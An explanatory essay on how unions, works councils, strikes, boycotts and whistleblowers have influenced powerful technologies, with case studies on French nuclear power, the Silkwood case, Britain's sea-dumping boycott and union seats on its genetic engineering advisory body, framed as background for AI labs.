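# How Unions and Works Councils Have Influenced Powerful Technologies, and What Could Work in AI Labs

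## The ways workers can influence what their employer builds

Employees mostly negotiate over pay, hours and job security, but some have also tried to influence what their employer builds, for whom and under what limits. Scientists, aerospace engineers, airline pilots, screenwriters and software developers have tried this through unions, elected workplace bodies, public committees, refusals to work and threats to quit. Many workers still want this influence. *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), based on interviews with 44 American tech workers who organise their colleagues, describes people fighting for control over both "the conditions of their work and the outputs of their labor".

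### Jobs, danger and purpose

Disputes about technology often mix objections about jobs, danger and purpose. For example, operators at a nuclear power station that is about to get a new control room may object that it will eliminate forty of their jobs, or that the new controls make an accident more likely, which endangers them and the people who live nearby. They may also object to the station itself because it produces plutonium for weapons. An employer can settle one of these objections without addressing the others, for instance by offering good severance pay while the station continues to produce plutonium.

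Labour law gives workers more say over their jobs than over what their employer builds. In the Netherlands, where these rights are strong, Netherlands Enterprise Agency's *Works council or staff representation* tells employers that staff may take part in decisions on "matters that directly affect them". American law draws a similar line, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *First National Maintenance Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1981) explains why. A cleaning company had ended its contract with a Brooklyn nursing home and dismissed its roughly 35 workers there without bargaining with their newly elected union. The Court held, by seven votes to two, that the company had to bargain over the effects of ending the contract, such as severance pay, but not over whether to end it. It distinguished management decisions by how directly they affect the employment relationship. Work rules and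 the order of layoffs affect it directly, while "product type and design", advertising and finance affect it only indirectly. By that reasoning, a dispute about what a product is for falls outside the duty to bargain almost by definition.

The Court also reasoned that managers may need speed, flexibility and secrecy, and that a union could use a duty to bargain to delay decisions. It added that contracts rarely gave unions a part in decisions about the scope of an enterprise, while clauses on advance notice and on the effects of such decisions were more common. This argument from custom is partly circular, because a union will seldom win a clause on a subject that the employer may refuse to discuss.

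Workplace safety is an old and accepted subject of bargaining. The U.S. Supreme Court recounts that when the House of Representatives proposed in 1947 to shorten the list of compulsory bargaining subjects, the shorter list still included health and safety "at the place of employment". It did not include danger to the public, although the same faulty valve can injure an operator and a neighbour. A union worried about a public hazard therefore has good reason to present it as a hazard to its own members.

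### Seven channels

In collective bargaining, a union negotiates an agreement with an employer on behalf of a defined group of workers, called the bargaining unit. The employer must first recognize the union as that group's representative, either voluntarily or because the law requires it. Workers can strike to press their demands, and the resulting agreement binds the employer. The law sets the scope of bargaining, meaning the subjects on which an employer must negotiate. Some unions have won technology agreements, which set how an employer may introduce new technology and what it must tell workers about it. A minority union campaigns without recognition, so it relies on publicity and on how badly the employer needs its members.

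All employees of a workplace, whether or not they belong to a union, elect its works council, and the law sets the council's rights. The council doesn't need to strike because it can rely on the courts, which may undo a decision if the employer bypassed the council. Works councils cover about 40 percent of German workers, according to *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026). Multinational companies may also have a European works council. The EU has revised the rules for these bodies, and member states have until 1 January 2028 to put the revision into national law, according to *Online consultation* by SBI Formaat, a Dutch organisation that trains employee representatives.

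Workers in some countries also elect members of the company board. These worker directors have a vote, but seeing plans before they are final is often more useful. Their votes alone seldom decide anything because, as Jäger and Schoefer point out, worker directors are almost always in the minority and shareholders can outvote them. Codetermination is the general name for a legal right to share in decisions, whether through board seats or a works council's consent.

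Unions can influence more than one employer through seats on a public body, such as those British unions held on the national advisory body for genetic engineering from 1976 to 1984. If a regulator adopts a condition that the unions proposed, the state enforces it on every competitor, so no firm loses business by obeying it. However, unions may hold only a few of the seats, and an advisory body depends on ministers to act.

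Workers can also refuse a particular task while continuing the rest of their work. This achieves less when the employer can easily find someone else to do the task. Many countries protect workers who walk away from serious and immediate danger. Workers who refuse because they think the product is wrong have much less protection, and the employer may treat the refusal as misconduct.

Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing to someone inside the organisation, a regulator, a court or the press. Unlike most of the other channels, it takes only one person, but its effect depends on what outsiders do with the information.

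When workers resign, the employer loses their skills and is sometimes embarrassed. But a single resignation may do little except rid managers of a critic. Staff can try to solve this with a conditional resignation pledge. They promise to leave if the employer crosses a stated line, but the promise binds them only once enough colleagues have signed. Keeping the promise can cost people a lot of money if they have unvested equity, which is shares or options they lose if they leave before a set date.

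Workers often combine several ways of influencing their employer. At Google, staff leaked information about Project Maven, a US Defense Department project to classify drone video, and signed an open letter after the press reported on it. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) credits workers and the media together with getting managers to leave the project.

### Being told, being heard and being able to block

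Rights to take part in decisions come in three strengths: information, consultation and consent. Dutch law contains all three. *Works Councils Act* (2023), an English text from the country's Social and Economic Council (SER), sets out how each would work if, for example, a Dutch software firm of 300 people planned to buy a system that logs keystrokes and scores each employee's output.

A right to information lets the works council learn what the employer is planning. A European Union directive (2015) defines information as data that the employer passes to the employees' representatives so that they can examine a subject. The council at the software firm could ask for the supplier's offer and a description of what the system records, and the director would have to supply whatever the council reasonably needs. If this were the council's only right, the director could hand over the documents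 and sign the contract the same day.

Consultation means that the employer hears the council before deciding. The EU's definition requires only an "exchange of views" and a dialogue. The Dutch act requires more when a firm introduces important technology. The director must give the council the plan in writing, with reasons and the expected consequences for staff, while advice "can still significantly affect the decision", and must meet the council at least once. A director who rejects the advice has to explain why and wait a month, during which the council can appeal to a specialised section of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. The judges can order the firm to reverse the decision, but only if they find that the director could not in fairness have reached it, and they may not infringe rights that third parties have acquired. Timing therefore matters, because a supplier with a signed contract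 might be such a third party.

Consent, which the Dutch act calls endorsement, lets the council block a decision. The keystroke system needs the council's consent because it monitors staff behaviour and performance. If the council refuses, the director can ask a local judge for permission, which the judge may grant only if the refusal is unreasonable or if important organisational, economic or social reasons require the system. If the firm goes ahead without endorsement or permission, the council has a month to declare the decision invalid. The firm also needs the council's consent for its internal whistleblowing procedure, which covers how it handles reports of suspected abuse.

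If the firm instead developed the keystroke system to sell to other companies, it would not need the council's endorsement. Every matter that needs endorsement concerns people who work in the firm, but the people whose keystrokes the system would log work elsewhere, and this council does not represent them. The council could claim a right to advise if the project were a major investment or a significant change in the firm's activities. The firm could normally proceed after hearing the advice and waiting out the month.

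### Exit and voice

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the standard account of what dissatisfied members of an organisation can do. They can leave, which he called exit, or try to change the organisation from within, which he called voice. Exit is simple for someone who has somewhere else to go, but managers learn from it that something is wrong and not much about what. Voice gives them more information, but it takes time and may bring reprisals. Colleagues who keep quiet benefit just as much from the results, so everyone is tempted to let others do the work. Employees also need to talk to each other before they can put a joint demand to management, so an employer that discourages such talk may never have to answer one.

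A credible threat of exit strengthens voice because it makes managers listen, but when people do leave, the organisation can lose those best able to press for change. Hirschman gave the example of a declining public school, where the parents who might have fought hardest for it move their children to private schools. The school then gets worse, with fewer people left to complain. In his account, loyalty delays departure long enough for voice to have a chance.

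Theorists disagree about whether speaking up has any power without a threat to leave. In formal models where two sides fight over a fixed sum, the stronger side concedes only to people who could leave. Critics reply that people who cannot leave have the most reason to organise, citing the protests that follow sharp rises in fuel prices. If both are right, scarce and well-paid specialists can make an unusually credible threat to leave, but because they can leave easily, they have less reason to build the organisation that would let them make that threat together.

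### Should workers have a say over direction?

One argument for giving workers influence is that the people who build a system often know its faults before directors or regulators do. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that unions may bring managers useful information and alternatives, even as it refused to require bargaining over closures. In Finland, a 1991 law introduced worker representation in firms with at least 150 employees and let firms and workers negotiate its form. The law mostly led to information sharing, and Jäger and Schoefer report a rise in labour productivity. This is some evidence that workers know things managers can use, but it does not show that workers would choose better products.

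The other argument is that owners gain from a product but may bear little of the harm it does, and a workforce that can withhold its labour is one of the few checks on their power inside the firm. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), discussing a *Wired* article by Alex Hanna and Meredith Whittaker, applies this argument to AI workers, whose specialised skills are hard to replace.

However, workers may put their own jobs first. The U.S. Supreme Court expected that a union consulted about a closure would nearly always try to delay or stop it. By the same logic, the staff of an arms factory will defend its weapons as long as their wages depend on them. Cases in which workers asked to make a different product even though they stood to lose by it would count against this view. Cases in which conscience and job security favored the same choice tell us little either way.

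Critics also object that engineers are unelected. This objection is weak when workers are only taking decisions away from shareholders, who are also unelected. It is stronger when staff refuse work that an elected government has ordered, or when a few hundred specialists with similar backgrounds decide a question that affects millions of people.

Another fear is that shared decisions slow innovation and scare off investors. The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted in 1979, in a passage that Jäger and Schoefer quote, that workers with a share in control would begin "eating it up", turning the firm's assets into personal gains until capital became hard to raise. A German reform allowed researchers to test this. From August 1994, new stock corporations no longer had to give workers a third of the board seats unless they grew past 500 employees, while older ones kept the obligation.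 Jäger, Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared companies founded shortly before and after the change and found that those with worker directors had, if anything, slightly more capital relative to their size. The prediction failed, but this tested only a weak form of shared control, since the workers could always be outvoted. Jäger and Schoefer still list the effect on innovation as an open question, and a right to block a product might have very different results from a minority vote.

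### Five questions for each case

These claims are easier to judge against particular cases, and the same five questions apply to all of them.

1. Whom did the union, council or group represent? A body that speaks for a whole workforce has a different claim from forty signatories, and the people most exposed to the product may be in neither.
2. What right did they hold? It may have been a right to information, consultation or consent, or no legal right at all.
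3. What could they withhold? Labour, skill, a signature, a vote and public silence are all possible answers.
4. What did they ask for? A demand about jobs that succeeds is no evidence of influence over purpose.
5. What changed? The employer may have been about to change course anyway, and a project that one firm drops may simply move to another.

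## Nuclear power: expert criticism, safety evidence and refusal to work

Governments badly wanted nuclear power in the 1970s, and unions tried to influence it in very different ways. In France, a union with members among reactor engineers published technical criticism of the national building programme and backed a strike at a plant that handled spent fuel. In Oklahoma, a union and a laboratory technician collected evidence of both contamination and doctored records at a plutonium plant. British seamen, who had the least technical knowledge of the three groups, refused to carry radioactive waste out to sea and came closest to getting what they asked for.

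### French engineers against the pace of building

After oil became expensive and unreliable in 1973, the French government turned quickly to nuclear power. On 6 March 1974, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced that work would start on thirteen nuclear power stations that year and the next. Six or seven more would follow each year until the end of the decade, according to the 1975 newspaper report *Plea for moratorium: French atomic power plan produces much opposition*.

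By then the state electricity company, Électricité de France (EDF), had given up the French gas-cooled reactor design for an American one cooled by pressurised water. The French design came from the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), the state's atomic research and production body, which paid some of its staff to leave after the switch. People at the CEA therefore had reasons besides its dangers to dislike the new programme.

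France's two largest union confederations disagreed about the plan. The CGT, which was close to the Communist Party, dominated at EDF and supported nuclear power. The CFDT, which had grown out of a Catholic union, had a following among engineers and technicians at the CEA. *Syndicalisme et environnement* (Bécot, 2015) traces the disagreement to different ideas about technology. The CGT saw technologies as neutral tools that did harm when the wrong people directed them, so it proposed state control as the remedy for pollution. The CFDT held that technical change was not neutral and wanted employees to help decide what industry produced. In 1970, its own activists warned that workers might choose according to old habits and pointed out that Soviet planning had done nothing to protect nature.

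Binctin and Cottin-Marx (2018), in *Nucléaire, une (dé)raison d'État*, interviewed Bernard Laponche, one of the CFDT's engineers. He had joined the CEA in 1961, did the physics calculations for EDF's first reactors and gave lectures in praise of nuclear power. The strikes of May 1968 turned him into an active trade unionist. As a staff representative, he met radiation protection engineers and workers from the plutonium factories, and learned of hazards he had never thought about. He recalled that everyone at the CEA did their own job without knowing much about anyone else's. The union was one of the few places where reactor physicists and the workers who decontaminated pipes shared what they knew.

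In the early 1970s the CFDT branch at Saclay, the CEA's main research centre, invited the mathematician Alexandre Grothendieck to speak. He told a packed hall that included furious managers that radioactive waste near the site was leaking. Laponche then talked to journalists about waste, and he believes this was safe only because he held union office.

Laponche and Jean-Claude Zerbib, a radiation protection engineer, wrote booklets for union members on how reactors worked, the fuel cycle, accidents and working conditions. Nothing similar existed at the time, and even the CEA's management liked them. A Paris publisher turned them into a book, *L'électronucléaire en France*, in 1975, and the Syndicat CFDT de l'énergie atomique published a new 532-page edition, *Le dossier électronucléaire*, in 1980. Laponche wrote the parts on reactor technology and safety, and the work convinced him that nuclear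 power was too dangerous. He had already left his research post in 1973 to work full time for the union, because he could not go on serving a project he condemned. He admits this was an easy way to leave, since the CEA continued to employ him and he stayed at Saclay.

The CFDT asked the government to suspend the building of new nuclear power stations. It did not ask for existing ones to close, and Bécot stresses that it never called for an end to nuclear power. An ecologist magazine complained about this in a November 1976 headline. By 1981 the union had a full alternative energy plan, which limited nuclear power to stations already running or nearly ready. Depaquit (1981) reports in *L'alternative énergétique* that the union's forecast of France's total energy use was about the same as the government's, so the plan didn't depend on the French agreeing to live with much less.

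Events supported the critics on two points. Laponche had argued that official forecasts of electricity demand were far too high. *Glut of energy embarrasses France*, a 1983 newspaper report, describes how recession and energy saving had kept demand below those forecasts. Laponche also says that the designers of France's reactors assumed a severe accident could not happen, but in 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Neither point did much to slow the programme.

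### The strike at La Hague

The plant at La Hague, on the Normandy coast, dissolves spent fuel and separates the plutonium and remaining uranium from the waste. Ghis Malfilatre (2019), in *De l'expérience ouvrière des risques au problème public des déchets nucléaires*, reconstructed what happened there from union archives and interviews. The quantity of fuel rose from 158 tonnes in 1969 to 245 in 1970. Fuel from the new water-cooled reactors was also much harder to handle, because each tonne left five to ten times as much plutonium and other radioactive products. The factory was a single line, so a fault at one stage stopped everything. To save time, managers encouraged workers to take apart and repair broken equipment while it was still contaminated.

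The average yearly radiation dose per CEA worker rose by 40 percent between 1967 and 1970, to the highest level of any CEA site. Doses rose even faster among contractors, who by 1972 were almost as numerous as the CEA's own staff. The decontamination unit treated 280 people in 1973 and 453 in 1974, although the workforce had not grown. The union got these figures from the plant's health and safety committee and its medical service, a good example of how a union can use a right to information.

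A reorganisation turned a safety dispute into a strike. In 1975 the government allowed the CEA to move its fuel factories into a subsidiary, Cogema, which the unions saw as the start of privatisation. The CFDT's atomic energy union decided to make a film. Management refused permission to shoot inside the plant, so the crew rebuilt part of it in a disused dairy in January 1976. A union official had used a forged pass to get the set designer into the plant while a friendly guard was on duty. Workers played themselves, wearing sealed suits in which some sweated off two or three kilos a day. The union's roughly 3,000 members paid for much of the film through a collection.

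Some of the local officials wanted to expose bad working conditions but feared that the film, *Condamnés à réussir* ("Condemned to Succeed"), would help people who wanted the plant shut. Its second half did go well beyond working conditions. It covered discharges into the sea, farmers who never saw the test results for their own milk, and mayors who had a new siren on the town hall but didn't know what to do if it sounded.

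The strike began in mid-September 1976. Tribune Socialiste (1976), the paper of a small left-wing party opposed to nuclear power, reported that the strikers wanted to secure their jobs, keep their existing benefits and stop safety from getting worse. They showed the film almost every night in cinemas, village halls and church rooms, about 200 times in all. In late November they held a conference on nuclear power in Cherbourg with other unions, scientists, ecologists and political parties. There, Michel Rolant of the CFDT's national executive called for a three-year halt to new sites. He also told the ecologists that spent fuel that could not be stored had to be reprocessed in the meantime, which meant La Hague had to keep operating.

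The CGT stayed away, and according to Tribune Socialiste it opposed the strike and accused the film of helping American technology. A CFDT official told the conference that the strikers would return to the plant on the Monday, though Ghis Malfilatre dates the end of the movement to late December.

They did not stop Cogema from taking over the plant. The film reached fifteen countries and gave the antinuclear movement facts that it could not have gathered alone, but public interest in the workers' health faded and the hazards remained. The strike was weak partly because it had little immediate effect. Power stations can keep spent fuel in pools of water for a good while, so the electricity supply continued and the government could wait.

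The strikers' motives are hard to separate. They were defending their status as CEA employees, and a halt to new reactors would also have eased the load on their factory. But several told Ghis Malfilatre that they knew they were undermining their own livelihoods. They refused to set aside their responsibilities as citizens when they were at work.

### What Mitterrand's election changed

The CFDT and Friends of the Earth campaigned together against the nuclear programme in the summer of 1979. That year François Mitterrand, the Socialist leader, signed a national petition for a new energy policy, and later promised to order no new power stations until the country had reconsidered. He won the presidency on 10 May 1981.

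The new government moved fast at first, freezing all nuclear projects on which construction had not begun. It also gave up Plogoff, a large station planned for the coast of Brittany, where residents had fought the police for two nights in 1980. The Christian Science Monitor's *Mitterrand 'freezes' French nuclear energy program* quoted the CFDT calling the decision on Plogoff "an act of justice". The Communists condemned the decision almost at once.

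By October the freeze was over. Prime Minister Pierre Mauroy gave a strongly pronuclear speech in the National Assembly, and Laponche remembers leaving in tears. The government cut the number of new reactors for the next two years from nine to six. In 1983 France had 32 reactors running and 27 more under construction. Multinational Monitor (1986) quoted a Friends of the Earth spokesman in Paris complaining that the Socialists had "followed the program of the Right".

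Laponche also lists the expansion of La Hague among the broken promises. But ASN, the French nuclear safety authority, dates the decree for the main extension to 12 May 1981, two days after the vote and before Mitterrand took office. His government let the decree stand.

The critics got so little because Mitterrand himself was not against nuclear power and depended on unions that would oppose the unemployment caused by deep cuts, according to the CIA's *Science and Weapons Daily Review* (1981). *France: the nuclear dream maintained*, in *Technology Review*, similarly names the CGT's mobilisation against a freeze as one of the reasons he changed course, alongside the old French wish for energy independence. Organised labour therefore did influence French nuclear policy in 1981, and the larger part of it pushed for more reactors.

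The CFDT's consolation was an agency for energy saving and renewable energy, which the government created in 1982 with Rolant as president. Laponche later became its director general. The agency had 400 to 600 staff and invested about five billion francs before a conservative government halved its budget and replaced both men in 1987. François Jacquemain, who directed the La Hague film, thought the agency was a political manoeuvre that paralysed part of the opposition by hiring its members.

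The unions also had seats on the energy commission of the national planning body, where they debated what to build with officials and energy companies. By Laponche's account, the commission concluded on economic grounds in 1983 that France no longer needed new nuclear stations, but the government continued to build them. Seats on an advisory body let the critics make their case and eventually win the argument, but gave them no power over the decision.

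### Karen Silkwood and the Kerr-McGee plant

The CFDT could draw on a national confederation and a publisher, but the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers (OCAW) branch at the Kerr-McGee plutonium plant near Crescent, Oklahoma, was small and struggling to survive. The plant made fuel rods for an experimental government reactor in Washington State. The branch had lost a strike in the winter of 1972–73, and in 1974 some employees petitioned for a vote to remove the union.

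Karen Silkwood, a 28-year-old laboratory technician, joined the branch's bargaining committee that summer and took responsibility for health and safety. In late September she and two colleagues flew to Washington, D.C., to see OCAW's national officials, Anthony Mazzocchi and Steven Wodka. The group then complained to the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency that regulated the plant. They described poor training, badly kept equipment and workers breathing in plutonium.

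Silkwood also told the union officials privately that she believed people in the laboratory were falsifying quality records for the fuel rods, including photographs of the welds that sealed them. A cracked weld could release radioactive material inside a reactor, so false records would endanger people far from Crescent and threaten the company's contract. Wodka asked her to collect documents quietly. The plan was to give them to a reporter at the *New York Times* while the union negotiated a new labor contract.

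Evidence also helped save the branch. In October, Mazzocchi sent two scientists to Crescent to explain to the workers that plutonium could cause cancer, which many had not understood. A few days later, the workers voted 80 to 61 to keep the union.

In their January 1975 report, the federal investigators upheld, wholly or in part, about half of OCAW's 39 health and safety complaints. They also confirmed that a technician had used a felt-tip pen to touch up photographic negatives of fuel rod welds. He said he was covering blemishes on the film, and the investigators did not find that defective rods had left the plant as a result. This was much less than Silkwood suspected, but quality records that could be altered so easily were a weak safeguard.

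### Her death: evidence and conjecture

On 5 November 1974 Silkwood found plutonium on her hands and clothes after work in a sealed glovebox. Tests showed more contamination on the next two days, and on 7 November inspectors found plutonium in her flat, including on food in the refrigerator. Doctors at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico examined her and estimated that the amount in her lungs was below the limit for nuclear workers.

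On the evening of 13 November she left a union meeting in Crescent to drive to Oklahoma City, where Wodka and the reporter, David Burnham, were waiting. Her car ran off the left side of the road and hit a concrete culvert, and she died.

The Oklahoma Highway Patrol concluded that Silkwood had fallen asleep at the wheel. The autopsy found a sedative in her blood, at a level that could have made her drowsy. An accident investigator hired by OCAW thought that another vehicle had pushed her off the road, citing dents at the back of her car. A colleague swore that Silkwood had carried a folder of papers out of the meeting, but nobody has produced it since. The FBI found no proof of foul play.

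The claim that Silkwood was murdered is therefore conjecture, as is any claim about who would have ordered it. No one has identified a second driver. It is also unknown how the plutonium got into her flat. Kerr-McGee suggested that she had taken it home herself to embarrass the company, while her supporters suspected that someone wanted to frighten or discredit her.

Her family sued over the contamination, but the trial did not decide how she died. Both sides accepted that the plutonium came from the plant. In 1979 a federal jury in Oklahoma rejected the theory that she had deliberately carried it home and awarded her estate $505,000 for injury and property damage, plus $10 million in punitive damages.

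An appeals court then struck out all of the award except $5,000 for her belongings. It held that the state's workers' compensation scheme covered her injury, and that only the federal government could punish a company over nuclear safety. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed on the second point by five votes to four. It held that Congress had reserved the regulation of nuclear safety to federal agencies but had never meant to take away the remedies that state law gave to injured people. The case went back for a new trial on punitive damages, and in 1986 Kerr-McGee settled for $1.38 million without admitting liability.

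Kerr-McGee had shown that it followed most federal rules, but after the 1984 ruling this was no longer a complete defence for any nuclear operator in the country. However, the ruling came almost ten years after the events, and through a family's lawsuit, not the union's right to bargain. OCAW had asked for a safer plant, but the plant closed at the end of 1975, when its government work ran out, and the union's members there lost their jobs.

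Silkwood had very little legal protection when she copied documents for the union. In 1978, Congress banned reprisals against nuclear workers who report safety violations, decades before legislators considered similar protection for staff at AI companies.

### The boycott of dumping at sea

Britain began dropping drums of radioactive waste into the Atlantic in 1949. The waste came from nuclear sites, factories and hospitals, and was low in radioactivity by the industry's standards. By the early 1980s a ship was taking drums every summer to a site several hundred miles south-west of Land's End, where the sea is about four kilometres deep. Greenpeace had been sending boats to obstruct the dumping since 1978, which drew great publicity but did not stop it.

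An international treaty, the London Dumping Convention, banned the dumping of highly radioactive waste and let governments license the rest. When its members met in London in February 1983, the Pacific island states of Kiribati and Nauru wanted a complete ban, and Spain, whose coast lay nearest to the Atlantic site, proposed a pause while scientists reviewed the risks. The pause passed by 19 votes to 6, with 5 abstentions. Britain and the United States voted against it.

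The vote was not binding, and the wording of the treaty allowed Britain to continue dumping. The British government announced that it would dump as usual that summer, saying that the method was safe and that the meeting had ignored the science.

The National Union of Seamen, led by its general secretary, Jim Slater, told its members not to crew the ship. Greenpeace had lobbied the union, and Slater argued that Britain should respect the international vote. The train drivers' union ASLEF, the National Union of Railwaymen and the Transport and General Workers' Union, which organised lorry drivers and dockers, agreed to join the boycott. It therefore covered the waste's transport by land to a port on the Severn, its loading and its voyage.

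It cancelled the 1983 voyage. In September the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the national federation of unions, backed the boycott, and the government then agreed with the TUC on an independent scientific review, led by the marine biologist Fred Holliday. His report, at the end of 1984, didn't find that past dumping had done serious harm. It recommended that Britain not resume dumping until international studies were complete and disposal at sea had been compared with storage and burial on land. In 1985 the treaty's members voted 25 to 6 to extend the pause indefinitely. In 1993 they agreed on a permanent ban, which came into force the next year. Britain abstained and later accepted it.

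The boycott almost certainly stopped the 1983 voyage, because the government had the waste, a ship and a stated intention to sail, and had just shown that it would ignore a vote it had lost. The boycott also led directly to the review. It contributed much less to the permanent ban. A majority of governments opposed dumping before any seaman refused to sail, and the Pacific states, Spain and Greenpeace campaigned against it for ten years. In October 1993, weeks before the decisive vote, a Russian ship emptied liquid radioactive waste into the Sea of Japan, and Japan, which had long defended dumping, turned against it. The seamen made Britain observe a pause it had rejected, at a time when British dumping each summer would have made the pause look meaningless.

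The waste did not disappear either. It stayed on land, where other workers had to look after it and other people lived near it.

### One step in the chain

The boycott needed very few people because the government needed only one ship's crew and could not easily replace it. Hundreds of thousands of union members elsewhere would have made no difference. If the government had found another crew, it would still have needed drivers and dockers, whose unions had also agreed to refuse. Even the Navy could not have taken the drums to sea if they were stuck at a railway siding. The timing also helped because the ship sailed only in summer, so a delay of a few months meant a lost year.

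The strikers at La Hague also controlled the reprocessing of fuel from the new reactors, which no other factory in France could take over. But reprocessing could be delayed, so they had less power than workers whose task has a deadline.

Expert criticism is even easier to bypass. The CFDT's engineers could explain the dangers of a reactor better than almost anyone outside EDF, and publishing made their knowledge available to every opponent of the programme. But the government did not need their sign-off. It had plenty of other engineers who would say the reactors were safe, and it could keep building while the argument continued. Such criticism works slowly, through voters and politicians, and it failed in 1981 when the politicians had to choose between two groups of unions.

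Silkwood had access to records that the union's officials could not see. For a few weeks no one could replace her, which made the effort fragile, and much of the evidence was lost when she died. The complaints that OCAW had already filed with the regulator survived. The loss is a reason to copy evidence early and give it to more than one person.

The seamen also had almost nothing to lose by refusing, since dumping provided only one voyage a year and no one's career depended on it. This makes the boycott weaker evidence that workers will protect the public. The unions did take a legal risk, because a 1982 law had exposed them to claims for damages over action that was not mainly about their members' own pay and conditions. Parliament removed protection from nearly all sympathy action in 1990, so a train drivers' union that joined such a boycott today would be in a much weaker legal position.

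### Unions that defended the reactors

Unions whose members built and ran reactors mostly wanted more of them. The CGT did because it believed in state industry, national independence and technical progress, and because its many members at EDF, who elected its officials, depended on nuclear power for their living. Eurofound's *Workplace elections at EDF and GDF* (2000) shows that the CGT still had more than twice the CFDT's support in that year's vote for employee representatives at the state electricity and gas companies.

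A dispute within the CGT suggests that jobs mattered as well as ideas. Bécot reports that the Alsace branch of the CGT's federation for public works staff supported closing Fessenheim, the region's nuclear station, against the position of the national confederation. The branch's members shared the CGT's general outlook with the power workers, but they did not work at the station and had less to lose from its closure.

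The people with the most to complain about often had the least say. Contractors at La Hague were receiving a growing share of the radiation, with weaker medical supervision than CEA staff and little job security. Residents downwind or near the discharge pipe had no vote in any union. A union elected by permanent staff does not necessarily ignore these groups, and the CFDT included contractors in its film, but such a union's officials depend on the permanent staff for re-election.

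Even the CFDT moved closer to the nuclear industry. Bécot (2018), in *The CFDT faced with the transformation of France's energy system (1973-1977)*, writes that as its activists worked more closely with ecologists in the 1970s, some parts of the union tried to limit the contact. He sees this as an early sign of the whole confederation's turn towards the political centre. Forty years after the La Hague strike, with the industry short of money, the CFDT's nuclear branches published the *Manifeste pour une filière française du nucléaire cohérente* (2016), with the La Hague branch among the signatories. They declared their attachment to the industry and asked the government to put critical skills and jobs first. The CGT's energy federation, FNME-CGT, made no such shift. In March 2026 it again called nuclear power an integral part of the answer to climate change and dependence on imported fuel,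 and supported the government's new round of reactors (FNME-CGT, 2026).

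## Genetic engineering in Britain: union seats on the national advisory body, 1976 to 1984

The seamen who stopped Britain from dumping radioactive waste in 1983 had no part in the decision to dump it. By then, other trade unionists had sat for years on the national body that reviewed proposed genetic engineering experiments.

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. A bacterium given this DNA copies it whenever it divides and may also produce something useful, such as human insulin. In 1971 Paul Berg's team at Stanford University was working with DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours. Robert Pollack, a virologist, warned that tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists asked colleagues worldwide to stop experiments that could give bacteria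 new drug resistance or toxins, or that put genes from animal and cancer viruses into them. About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most of the work under safeguards, but not the most dangerous experiments. Huzair (2020), in *Risk and regulatory culture*, points out that nobody there represented wider society.

### How the unions got their seats

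Britain had a recent reason to worry about laboratory accidents. In March 1973 a technician caught smallpox after watching an experiment at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine. Doctors suspected meningitis and put her on an open ward. She recovered, but two people visiting another patient caught smallpox from her and died.

Huzair argues that this outbreak led British officials to see genetic engineering mainly as a danger to laboratory staff, while Americans worried more about an epidemic among the public. On this view, union involvement was "inevitable". Hansard, the official record of Parliament, suggests that unions had to press for a role. An official working party under the botanist Lord Ashby concluded in January 1975 that the research should continue with precautions, and that compulsory controls would be too difficult. That July, according to Hansard's *Health and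 Safety* (1975), the Labour MP Doug Hoyle asked for a safety committee on which unions would represent the employees doing the work.

In August the Education Secretary, Fred Mulley, appointed another working party, under the bacteriologist Sir Robert Williams, to write a code of practice. It had no union members. In December Hoyle asked why Mulley had not invited the Association of Scientific, Technical and Managerial Staffs (ASTMS), a union whose members included many laboratory scientists and technicians. Mulley replied that he preferred a small group of experts who represented no particular interest, but that the group would consult the unions (Hansard, 1975).

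*The international politics and operational control of potentially dangerous technology* (Russell, 1984) traces ASTMS's interest in genetic engineering to a member, a biochemist who had heard about the issue from contacts in the United States. Donna Haber of ASTMS saw a chance to prevent harm, whereas the union was more used to going to court after it had happened. ASTMS used the consultation to lobby the working party to recommend a central committee that included trade unionists. The working party did so in 1976, and the government accepted the plan.

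The Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG) met for the first time that December. Its job, as the new Education Secretary, Shirley Williams, told MPs in Hansard (1976), was to examine proposals from laboratories, assess the hazards and advise on precautions. It had nineteen members:

| Category | Members |
|---|---|
| Scientific and medical experts | 8 |
| Nominees of the TUC, representing laboratory employees | 4 |
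| Representatives of the public interest | 4 |
| Representatives of industrial management | 2 |
| The chairman, by Russell's count, or a representative of university heads, by Huzair's | 1 |

Shirley Williams limited the number of scientists on the advisory body who did genetic engineering, because Britain had so few that they would otherwise have in effect regulated themselves.

The unions only partly controlled their four seats. The TUC put forward names, but the minister made the appointments, and she remarked that consulting an organisation did not mean accepting its recommendations. The Association of University Teachers wanted a seat but failed to get the TUC's backing. Much depended on the minister, as the case of Jerome Ravetz showed. Ravetz, a historian of science, represented the public interest and often criticised official policy. After two years the department asked him to stand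 down for the sake of "balance and continuity", although he wanted to stay and two of the other three public members wanted to leave.

### One proposal, from the laboratory to GMAG's advice

In the autumn of 1978, a biologist at a British university who wanted to put human DNA into bacteria would start with her institution's biological safety officer, who was responsible for precautions, and its safety committee, on which staff had representatives. A technician who would handle the bacteria could raise objections there before anyone in London saw the plan. By June 1978, only one British institution still lacked a separate committee for each of its sites, according to Hansard's *Genetic Engineering and Manipulation* (1978).

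The biologist would then send her proposal to GMAG and to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the government's workplace inspectorate. GMAG's members looked at the experiment, the laboratory's equipment and the training of everyone involved, including the technicians. They placed the experiment in one of four containment categories. Even Category I required at least the precautions that laboratories took with common disease organisms, and Category IV was for the most hazardous work. American scientists could look up their experiment in published guidelines, but GMAG judged each proposal separately and built up case law.

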